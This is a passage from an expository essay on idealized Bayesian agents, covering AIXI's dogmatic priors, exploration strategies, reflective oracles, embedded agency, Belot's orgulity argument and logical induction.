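so the agent tries it. If the credence is 0.05, the same plan is worth only about 4.8, and the agent plays A. Nothing it sees from A bears on B, so in the next round its credence is still 0.05 and it plays A again. If B does in fact pay, the agent misses half of the available reward for ever.

The agent has made no mistake by its own standards. Its forecasts of A's payments are perfect, which is all that Hutter's convergence result guarantees. Like the person who can't tell a nickel from a dime by tossing it, the agent lacks the relevant evidence. But the agent could get that evidence by pulling a lever once, and its prior keeps it from doing so.

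Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, described an extreme case of this. For any computable policy, such as always playing machine A, they considered an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "going to hell", and they call a prior that gives such an environment a large weight "dogmatic".

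Their construction has an adjustable number ε. The punishing environment gets a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary universal prior gets the rest, ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. Let's measure prospects on a scale where 1 is the highest reward for ever. Departing from the policy is then worth at most

0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

So the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, and machine A gives it 0.5. While it follows the policy, it never tests the threat. The punishing environment and the ordinary prior then make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change.

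A dogmatic prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment on AIXI's list. It would be nearly harmless for prediction, because it gives the ordinary prior a weight of 1/11. By the bound on a mixture's losses, it can therefore lose at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, more than the ordinary prior on any sequence. But when AIXI has to act, the damage can be permanent. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, a suitable dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right.

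Leike and Hutter give another bad prior for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the agent has two buttons and only one round. For every environment in which the left button gives a reward and the right one doesn't, this prior includes an equally weighted copy with the buttons swapped. The agent then expects the same reward from either button. For more rounds, the prior includes a copy for every possible pattern of swaps, so every policy is optimal.

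### How little "optimal" can mean

AIXI is Pareto optimal even with these priors, which suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak criterion. In fact, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones.

No policy Q can do at least as well as another policy P in every computable environment and better in some, even if P never does anything. If Q does better than P somewhere, the two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can then describe an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one P would take, and 0 forever otherwise. P does better than Q there. The environment is computable even if P isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

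Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. AIXI ranks first when measured with the prior it uses. If we give it a dogmatic prior and measure it with the ordinary one, it can score close to the lowest possible value. With another universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the highest possible value.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the universal machines behind these priors are unnatural, so one can object that nobody would choose such priors. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and found that the probabilities he needed don't exist. We could instead require a short translation program to and from some reference machine, but then we'd have to choose that machine.

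I think this violates the fourth requirement for complete clarity, independence from the prior, more seriously than anything in the theory of prediction. Predictors with different universal priors still see the same data, but agents with different priors can act differently from the first round, see different data, and never get the evidence that would settle their disagreement.

### Exploring on purpose

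The usual repair is to make the agent explore more than its expected rewards would justify. In 2013 Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp, an agent that normally maximizes expected reward but explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. In every computable environment, the gap between its true expected future reward and the highest achievable tends to zero when averaged over time, whichever universal prior it has.

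Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. In the slot machine example, an agent with credence 0.05 that B pays would try B after about 20 picks on average. With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in eleven would initially come from the ordinary prior, which carries no special threat. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning its expected shortfall from the best available prospects tends to zero.

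Leike and Hutter point out, however, that exploring requires BayesExp to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the threat of hell is real, these actions ruin BayesExp, while the timid agent with the dogmatic prior does well.

The guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, so an agent that falls into a pit with no way out also meets it, since no other action would help. We therefore can't call the exploring agent more rational just because it has the guarantee. Whether an agent should explore depends on the chance that it can recover from a mistake, and an agent new to the world has only its prior to judge that by.

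### A sentence about one's own credence

AIXI's list of environments also leaves out worlds that contain AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI isn't even limit computable, so no program can approach its choices by repeated revision. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and a finite calculation may never reveal the tie. They also prove that a limit-computable version exists if the agent may take any action within some fixed margin of the best, since it then doesn't have to detect ties. But neither version is computable, and two copies of AIXI playing matching pennies would each lack a grain of truth about the other.

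A reasoner that has beliefs about itself can face sentences for which no credence is stable, and more computing power doesn't help. If it always knows its own credences, one such sentence is L: "My credence in L is below 0.5." If its credence in L is below 0.5, it knows that L is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.5 or more, it knows that L is false, so its credence should be 0.

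In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that rationality can require incoherent credences in such cases. We can see why by scoring the credences with the squared penalty.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | Is L true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

The best coherent pair of credences is 0.5 and 0.5. Credences of 0.5 and 1 are incoherent, because they sum to 1.5, but their penalty is half as large, and no other pair has a lower one. This resembles the case of the mind-reader who makes a proposition true or false depending on someone's credences.

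Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's way of judging accuracy has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, the person with the best score has credence 0.5 in L, which makes L false, so their most accurate credence in "L and L" is 0. They would then have different credences in two sentences that are obviously equivalent. Another reply is that beliefs should fit the facts, whereas under this method a credence scores well partly because it makes L false. I find this objection to the scoring method convincing, but it doesn't tell the reasoner what credence to have in L.

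One way out is to weaken the assumption of perfect self-knowledge very slightly. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a coherent reasoner can know its own credences to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. Such a reasoner can have credence 0.5 in L. It is certain that this credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5, but unsure whether it is below 0.5. So it has no grounds for calling L true or false. The third requirement, self-knowledge, therefore fails only at a single point.

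### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein turned Christiano's idea into a device called a reflective oracle. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary black box that a program can consult. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider programs that can toss coins, consult the oracle, and output 0 or 1. We ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It follows three rules:

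- If the program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases it may answer either way, or choose at random.

The program in the question may itself consult the same oracle, which is why the oracle is called reflective.

A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 0 with probability 0.7, so the rules require the oracle to answer no every time. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability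 exactly 1/2. This is consistent, because the rules dictate the oracle's answer only when the probability is above or below 1/2.

The oracle handles programs that may never halt in a similar way. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.7. Between those values its answer is unconstrained, so it can treat the program as if it output 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Because of this freedom, the oracle's answers don't reveal which programs halt, and Leike and colleagues prove that it can't be used to solve the halting problem.

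They also prove that one such oracle is limit computable. Their procedure numbers all possible questions. At stage k it has approximate answers to the first k questions, and it runs the programs they concern for k steps to check that no answer breaks the rules. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones, but the answers eventually converge.

### Players who share an oracle

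We can now build the class of strategies that game theorists were looking for. It consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle, including all the computable strategies. The class also contains a weighted average of all its strategies, which a player can use as its prior.

The best replies are in the class too. Suppose a player expects 0.7 from showing heads and 0.4 from showing tails. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

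(0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes, and the player shows heads. If heads and tails are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. That does no harm, since the player is indifferent anyway.

This also explains how Bayesians can come to play at random in matching pennies. Suppose both players know each other's strategies, and the oracle's answers made the matcher show heads 60% of the time. The evader would do better with tails, so the oracle's answers would have to make it show tails every time. The matcher would then do better with tails too and would never show heads, which contradicts the 60%. Only even odds for both players are consistent. The players don't have to prefer randomness, because the oracle supplies it when they are indifferent.

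A grain of truth isn't always enough, because dogmatic priors can trap players who don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher that repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the evader always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the evader one third. Each could win every round by changing its strategy, but with suitable priors neither tries, because each expects to do worse if it does. Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of a best reply tends to 1.

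The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, found that it hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this class approach equilibrium in any known, computable, infinitely repeated game. They also correct the earlier paper's claim that the players must know their opponents are Bayesian.

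The main weakness is the assumption that the players share an oracle. Reflective oracles can differ where the rules don't determine an answer, so players who share one have already settled on one of several consistent sets of expectations. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only as natural as this assumption. The strategies are also only limit computable, so a player with a deadline has to act on an approximation, and Putnam's argument applies to computable approximations of these strategies as it does to those of the universal prior. The theory therefore shows that players can predict each other without contradiction, but leaves open how well real players could do it.

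### Being part of the world

Even with an oracle, these agents treat their own choices as coming from outside the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such agents "decoupled". It applies the term even to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that models its own behaviour, because Self-AIXI doesn't regard itself as part of the environment. The paper also introduces the reflective universal inductor, a new variant of the reflective-oracle framework, as another tool for agents that reason about one another.

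The difference can matter in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A decoupled agent estimates the chance that the other player will cooperate, then compares its own two actions. Whatever the estimate, it expects to earn exactly 1/4 more by defecting. But an agent may know that the other player is running an identical program on identical inputs. If it treats its own action as a fact about a world that contains both programs, it expects 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because neither player's choice causes the other's. The question doesn't arise for the decoupled agent, because its model can't represent a link between the two choices.

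In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant list the problems that an agent avoids by being outside its world. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controls, can hold a model of the whole game in mind, and doesn't have to worry that something in the game will alter their brain. People and robots differ from the player because they are made of the same material as the world around them.

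One problem is how an agent should weigh options it knows it won't take. Suppose an agent is choosing between $5 and $10 and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The usual ratio formula for its credence in any outcome, given that it takes the $10, then gives 0/0, which is undefined. The probability axioms therefore allow it to believe that the $10 would turn out to be worthless. If it believes this, it takes the $5, as it predicted.

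Size is also a problem, because an agent that is a small part of its world generally can't have a complete description of that world among its hypotheses. A memory of 10 bits can be in 1,024 states, while a world of 30 bits can be in about a billion. Each state of the memory therefore has to stand for about a million states of the world on average, unless the laws of that world rule out nearly all of them. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to let such an agent use incomplete descriptions.

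An embedded agent can also change itself or build a successor. It can't check a more capable successor by predicting everything the successor will do, because an agent that could do that would already be as capable. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who build advanced AI systems have the same difficulty.

Finally, an embedded agent has parts that may work against each other. Suppose an agent searches many programs for one that does well at some task, then runs it. That program may have its own aims, which happened to produce good results during the search. AIXI also considers a vast number of programs, but it uses them only to calculate probabilities, and nothing in its definition allows a program to interfere with the calculation.

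## From 2013: whether Bayesians must be overconfident about their own success

A reasoner might know its own credences almost perfectly and still misjudge how reliable they are. In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that Bayesians can't avoid this mistake. In his paper's example of the coin whose tosses never reveal its denomination, a Bayesian can foresee the failure. But on some other questions, a Bayesian must be certain of reaching the truth, even though by one standard nearly every possible sequence of data would lead to failure. Belot calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

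### A question that no finite record settles

Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, and wants to know whether it contains only finitely many 1s. Any finite record is compatible with both answers, but the complete sequence settles the question. By Lévy's theorem, the reasoner therefore assigns probability 1 to its credence converging to the truth.

Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a hypothesis if, after any finite record, some further data would bring the reasoner's credence in it to at least 1/2 and other data would bring it below 1/2. A prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss isn't open-minded about "eventually all zeros", because it gives that hypothesis probability 0, and a million 0s in a row wouldn't change that.

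We can make an open-minded prior by giving half the credence to fair tosses forever and half to the tosses stopping at some point, with every later bit being 0. Of the second half of the credence, 1/2 goes to stopping before the first toss, 1/4 to stopping after one toss, 1/8 to stopping after two, and so on.

| Bits shown | Credence in "eventually all zeros" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
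| then two 0s | 0.58 |
| then a 1 | 0.06 |
| then five 0s | 0.57 |
| then a 1 | 0.001 |
| then eleven 0s | 0.57 |

The 1s here are at positions 1, 4 and 10, and we can continue the pattern with 1s at 22, 46 and so on. The credence climbs back to 0.57 before each new 1. The sequence has infinitely many 1s, so the right answer is no, but the reasoner never settles on it. With longer runs of 0s, its credence would swing between almost 0 and almost 1.

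Other methods have the same difficulty. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* (2017) uses an argument from Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour to show that no method eventually gives the right answer for every sequence. If further data can always change a method's answer, some sequence of bits keeps changing it forever. If the answer becomes fixed after some record, it is wrong for some continuations of that record.

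Learning the sequence itself is much easier. Someone could always guess that all the remaining bits are 0s. After seeing a million bits, for example, they would have the first million correct, so their guesses converge to the true sequence as they see more bits. But every sequence they guess is eventually all zeros, so they will always think the answer is yes, whatever the truth is.

### Two meanings of "small"

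The open-minded reasoner's own prior assigns probability 0 to failure. After a 1 at position k, it takes k + 1 zeros to bring the credence back above 1/2. If the bits are fair tosses, the chance of this is 1/2^(k+1), and the chances for all positions after the 20th add up to less than one in two million. This sum approaches 0 as the starting position increases, so with probability 1 the credence eventually stays low. If the tossing stops, all later bits are 0 and the credence goes to 1.

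Belot measures the failures differently, using a concept from topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if we can extend any finite string of bits to a longer one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. Mathematicians regard meagre sets as negligible and call their complements comeagre, or typical. Unlike probability, this standard doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

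A set can have probability 1 and still be meagre. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the frequency of 1s converges to one half with probability 1. The set of sequences in which the frequency stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from the thousandth bit on is nowhere dense, because any finite string of bits can be followed by enough 1s to push the frequency above 0.6. After 500 ones in 1,000 bits, for example, another 251 ones are enough. The same is true for any other starting point. Every sequence whose frequency converges to one half belongs to one of these nowhere dense sets, so the set of all such sequences is meagre.

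A game gives an equivalent definition. Two players take turns adding finite strings of bits to a sequence. The first wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a given set, and the second wins if it doesn't. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. A typical property is therefore one that the second player can guarantee by intervening infinitely often, whatever the first player does.

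Such an opponent can also defeat any open-minded reasoner. On each turn, the opponent adds bits that bring the reasoner's credence to at least 1/2, and then bits that bring it back below 1/2. An open-minded prior's credence therefore keeps crossing 1/2 forever on all but a meagre set of sequences, so failure is typical. The fair-coin prior fails only on the sequences that are eventually all zeros, which form a meagre set, but it limits its failures this way by ruling those sequences out from the start.

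Belot objects that someone choosing a prior can see that every candidate fails on infinitely many sequences, but once they adopt one, they must give probability 0 to failing. They can't think their method suits the problem and still allow some chance that it will fail. He doesn't blame Bayesians for the failures themselves, since no method succeeds at this task.

Belot considers two replies. A Bayesian could dismiss the sequences that cause failure as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the hypothesis that life is a dream. But observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence, which isn't normally true of sceptical scenarios. A Bayesian could also forbid open-minded priors. Belot thinks this would be strange, because someone studying a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic could reasonably think no finite record would ever settle which it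 is.

Forbidding them wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because a related failure affects every prior. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of snow each day, and it snows exactly when that probability is below one half. Then it never snows on days when the forecast is at least one half. Every Bayesian forecaster gives probability 0 to this kind of lasting mismatch between forecasts and frequencies, yet Belot shows that such mismatches are typical.

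### Does the topological standard matter?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms answered a similar worry in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024). He thought it made no sense for a Bayesian to ask why the real situation shouldn't be in the set with probability 0, because that probability is the Bayesian's own degree of belief: "You do believe that the real situation is not in that set".

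Diaconis and Freedman took the same view of someone who really holds a precise prior. But the answer is less convincing for someone who adopted the prior only because the theory requires one.

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argued in 2018 that topological typicality is a poor standard for credences. If we couldn't give probability 1 to a meagre set, we couldn't believe that a coin was fair and its tosses independent. They also showed that in a typical sequence the frequency of 1s comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Even more oddly, then, a stricter rule that gave every meagre set probability 0 would require us to be certain that the frequency would behave this way.

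Simon Huttegger objected more generally in 2015 that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief, so we shouldn't expect one to determine values in the other.

Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot needs a much weaker premise than the rules Cisewski and colleagues attack. He only has to say that people may sometimes doubt their success when failure is typical, not that everyone must. Standard Bayesianism never permits such doubt. This is a fairer reading of Belot, and the example of the fair coin doesn't refute the weaker premise. But Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to the view that topology is irrelevant, and think the argument still needs to explain when and why confidence should follow topological typicality.

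### Changing what counts as a belief

Huttegger also proposed avoiding distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to make. His approach replaces the usual sets of sequences with a metric Boolean algebra, in which the distance between two events is the probability that exactly one of them happens. Events at distance 0 count as the same, so an event with probability 0 is the same as the impossible event. The reasoner therefore no longer has to be certain that a possible failure won't occur.

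The drawback is that the prior now determines which questions we can ask. For a reasoner with the fair-coin prior, "eventually all zeros" is the same event as a contradiction, even though anyone can understand the question and a sequence could have the property.

Brian Weatherson (2015) recommended imprecise credences, which represent a reasoner's opinion by a set of priors instead of a single one. Suppose the set contains the fair-coin prior and the open-minded prior above. If the sequence is eventually all zeros, the fair-coin prior's credence that it is will stay at 0 for ever. The open-minded prior gives probability 1/2 to the sequence being eventually all zeros, and so at least 1/2 to the fair-coin prior failing. So although each prior gives probability 0 to its own failure, the reasoner isn't certain that all its credences will converge to the truth.

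This is a natural way to represent modesty, but it has the difficulties of credal sets, which need a new decision rule and may prevent learning if they are too wide.

### Giving up countable additivity

The addition rule in the probability axioms covers any finite number of mutually exclusive propositions. Countable additivity extends the rule to infinite lists, so the credence that at least one proposition on the list is true must equal the sum of the credences in the individual propositions. Lévy's theorem depends on this stronger rule.

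The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that rationality did not require countable additivity. He imagined a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If each ticket had a chance of one in a thousand, the chances of 1,001 tickets would add up to more than 1. If each had a chance of 0, countable additivity would make the chance that some ticket wins 0. So a countably additive reasoner can't believe the lottery is fair. A reasoner who only has to satisfy finite additivity can, by giving each ticket credence 0 and the proposition that some ticket wins credence 1.

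Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, used this freedom to answer Belot. A finitely additive Bayesian can be less than fully confident of converging to the truth, and Elga argues that allowing this doesn't make Bayesianism more vulnerable to the charge of being too subjective. Nielsen and Stewart went further, proving that some finitely additive priors give positive probability to failure on every question where that prior's failures are typical. They also showed how to turn any ordinary prior into a finitely additive one that is modest in this way, without changing its probabilities for finite strings of bits.

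### Modest beforehand, certain afterwards

In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) deny that this is really modesty, because a reasoner may start with a positive credence that it will fail and still become certain of a falsehood as the data come in. They point out that in Elga's example, which concerns whether the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.9, the reasoner gives probability 1 to becoming certain of a falsehood.

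De Finetti's lottery can produce such a case. Suppose a machine starts by producing 1s either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and later switches permanently to the other rate. The lottery determines when it switches. For any number of bits, the reasoner gives probability 0 to the switch having happened by then, since only finitely many tickets would have made it happen that early.

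If 90 of the first 100 bits are 1s, the reasoner gives odds of 9^80 to 1 that the machine started at the 90% rate. It expects a later switch to 10%, so it becomes almost certain that the long-run frequency of 1s will be 0.1. But the switch always happens at some finite time, and after that the bits come at their final rate. The reasoner mistakes this for the starting rate and becomes certain of the wrong long-run frequency. It can predict this error in advance, but conditionalization still leads it to make the error.

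Gong and colleagues argue that the initial doubt has no effect on what the reasoner does later. A reasoner that has to bet on the long-run frequency after a million bits will bet as confidently as one that never expected to be deceived. It also can't correct itself by noticing that it is certain of a falsehood, because that feels the same as being certain of a truth.

They find the same problem in one of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions. Suppose a reasoner gives weight 0.9 to an ordinary prior for coin tosses and 0.1 to a special finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to every comeagre set. The reasoner then has credence 0.1 that the frequency of 1s will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. But the special prior gives every finite string a probability of either 0 or 1, so it predicts one particular sequence bit by bit. It also gives that complete sequence probability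 0, because a single sequence is a meagre set. As soon as the data differ from the predicted sequence, the special prior's weight falls to 0, and the credence in endless swings falls to 0 permanently. So the reasoner starts with credence 0.1 that it will become certain of a falsehood.

Nielsen and Stewart's other construction, which keeps an ordinary prior's probabilities for finite strings, has a different fault. Its credence in endless swings is 1 from the start, and no evidence can change it. Mixing this prior with the ordinary one could lower the credence to 0.1, but it would then stay at 0.1 for ever. The two priors give every finite string the same probability, so no data can shift the weight between them.

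These examples show that a positive credence in failure isn't enough for modesty, because the reasoner may ignore that doubt exactly when it matters. The examples don't establish that every finitely additive prior is deceptive in this way.

### Modesty that no program can have

A computable reasoner can't use this escape from Belot's argument. Lopez-Wild proves that every computable probability measure on spaces such as the set of infinite bit sequences is countably additive. He concludes that countable additivity is the right rule for reasoners with limits like ours.

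Computing an ordinary prior means computing its probabilities for finite strings of bits. Countable additivity then determines the probabilities of all events that depend on the infinite sequence. Without countable additivity, the probabilities for finite strings don't determine many of these, as Nielsen and Stewart's second construction shows. A program could make all the next-bit forecasts of the modest reasoner in that construction, but its immodest counterpart would make the same ones. The special priors in their first construction come from the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such objects exist without providing a way to construct them.

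In *Edenic Orgulity*, Belot (2023) also thinks that at least some rational priors should be computable, and that this is an obstacle to the finitely additive reply. The theorem doesn't affect a reasoner with unlimited powers, and it doesn't show that it is reasonable for the rest of us to be certain of success. A computable reasoner with a single coherent prior can't be modest in the way Belot wants, but one could take this as a reason to give up the single prior.

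### Which questions cause the trouble

Zaffora Blando classifies questions by how data bear on them and finds that many ordinary questions cause no conflict between the two standards. Her positive results assume that the prior has full support, meaning it gives positive probability to every finite string of bits.

If a fixed number of bits settles a question, such as whether the first hundred patients in a trial all recovered, the reasoner learns the truth on every sequence. The same is true of continuous quantities, such as a temperature that the bits specify more and more precisely.

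Success is also typical when a finite record could prove one of the answers, as with the question of whether a 1 will ever appear. The fair-coin prior gives "yes" probability 1 and fails on only one sequence, the one with all 0s. The result extends to questions that some method could decide in the limit, changing its answer only finitely many times on every sequence.

"Eventually all zeros" lies just beyond this boundary. Some methods settle on yes whenever the answer is yes, but none of them also settles on no whenever the answer is no. Zaffora Blando proves that, from this level of complexity upwards, for every computable prior with full support there is some question on which success has probability 1 but is meagre. Belot's problem is therefore more widespread, since it can arise even when the prior is not open-minded.

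Her example uses algorithmic randomness, a theory of when an individual sequence looks typical of a given probability distribution. In Per Martin-Löf's version, a test is a series of ever smaller sets of sequences that a program can list. The first set has probability at most 1/2, the next at most 1/4, and so on. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of the sets. For example, a fair coin produces 0 at the second position with probability 1/2, at both the second and fourth with probability 1/4, and so on, so a sequence with 0 at every even position fails the test made of these sets. A sequence is random if it passes every test.

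There are only countably many tests, and the sequences that fail any given test have probability 0, so a reasoner with the fair-coin prior is certain that the sequence is random. It stays certain whatever it sees. But the frequency of 1s converges to one half in every random sequence, and the sequences with this property form a meagre set, so the reasoner is wrong on a typical sequence.

Zaffora Blando also uses these ideas to identify sequences on which learning succeeds. Kurtz randomness, a weaker kind of randomness, requires a sequence to have every probability-1 property that a program could confirm from a finite record. On any such sequence, the reasoner converges to the truth about every quantity that a program can compute with probability 1. If the prior has full support, these sequences are typical by both standards.

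A sequence is called 1-generic if, for any property that a program could confirm from a finite record, the sequence either has the property or has a finite beginning that rules it out. The sequence of all 0s isn't 1-generic, because it never contains a 1 but no finite beginning rules out a later 1. On 1-generic sequences, which are topologically typical, a reasoner with full support succeeds on a large class of questions, including whether something that a program can recognize will ever happen.

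### Two games in the Garden of Eden

*Edenic Orgulity* turns Belot's argument into a decision problem, which makes it harder to dismiss as a dispute about topology. The Gardener of Eden has two coins, one whose chance of heads is a rational number, such as 2/3, and one whose chance is irrational, such as 1/√2. He tosses a fair coin to choose between them, then tosses the chosen coin forever. A player makes a new guess after each toss and wins if the guesses converge to the truth. The prize is a piece of fruit, and the penalty for losing is very unpleasant.

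In the first game, the player has to guess the long-run frequency of heads. A player who guesses the proportion of heads so far has no chance of losing, whatever the coin's bias.

In the second game, the player must guess whether that frequency is rational. Every strategy either has some chance of losing for every rational bias in some interval, or has no chance of winning for a large set of irrational biases. A Bayesian who gives positive credence to every rational bias has the second problem. An irrational number can be extremely close to one fraction, even closer to another, and so on, so the evidence can repeatedly lead the Bayesian back to guessing "rational".

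Belot thinks a cautious person could rationally play the first game and decline the second. But a standard Bayesian gives probability 1 to winning either game with a suitable strategy, and so plays both despite any finite penalty. Belot thinks this is because Bayesians ignore the difference between chances they know and credences they supplied themselves. The player knows that the coin is equally likely to have a rational or an irrational bias, but knows nothing about how the Gardener chose the two biases.

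A Bayesian can reply that someone who really has the prior should trust it here as in any other bet. But that person must then be willing to risk any finite penalty for a piece of fruit, based on opinions that may have no evidence behind them. An agent that treats every bias as possible and judges each strategy by its worst case would act like Belot's cautious person, playing the first game but declining the second if the penalty were large enough.

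## From 2016: logical induction, a theory of belief for reasoners still computing

The dispute over Bayesian modesty is about reasoners whose credences are coherent from the start. A computable reasoner that believes ordinary arithmetic can't be one of them, because no program can compute coherent credences that give even a weak set of arithmetical axioms a probability above zero. It still needs a standard for judging its credences while it is calculating. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat credences as market prices and require that no fast betting program can make unlimited money at limited risk by trading at those prices. They prove that a program can meet this requirement.

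The theory is about credences that change through thought alone. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the roll of a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of the square root of 10. Someone who can't see the die should have a credence of 0.1 that it shows a 7, however long they think. A reasonable credence that the digit is a 7 may be 0.1 after a minute's thought, 0.01 after a day's, and eventually 0.

### Prices, traders and a slow theorem prover

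Time is divided into days. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, such as the Peano axioms, and keeps a list of what it has proved. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a credence of 0.3. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the prices it sets.

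A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including the current day's. The trader is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A tiny change in a price must also make only a tiny difference to the trader's orders.

Many shares never pay out, because the axioms leave some sentences undecided. We therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the theorem prover's list so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

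Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, and then gains $0.50 a day forever. A trader can also profit from two sentences, A and B, even if neither is provable. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then lists "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

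A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. This is a weaker demand than immunity to every Dutch book, which requires logical omniscience. Eells objected that Hacking's bookmaker, who is as ignorant as the bettor, would excuse any incoherence the bettor hadn't noticed. Logical induction meets this objection because its traders include every efficient program, even those that use patterns the reasoner hasn't noticed.

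### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for any theorem prover in four steps:

1. List the traders. The list pairs every program with every possible time limit, and a program may trade only if it produces valid orders within its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n entries trade.
2. Cap their losses. Each trader has one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. If a copy's orders could lose more than its budget in some remaining possibility, the program scales them down.
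3. Combine them. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the program adds up all the weighted orders. The weights shrink so fast that all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. Set the prices. The program searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader gains at most $0.50 on the first day, $0.25 on the second, and so on, so its total gains never reach $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would also gain without limit. Even if that copy had a weight of only 1/1,024, its gains would eventually outweigh the $2 that the others could lose, and the combined trader would gain more than $1. This is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

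Suitable prices always exist. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the combined trader trades at all, it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither can make a profit. The program can't always find these prices exactly, so it tries lists of fractions until one is close enough.

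The argument would fail if traders could react abruptly. For the sentence "the price of this sentence is below $0.50 today", an abrupt trader could buy at every price below $0.50 and sell at every other price, and it would profit whatever the price was. A trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises must have some price at which it does neither.

### Betting on the digits of π

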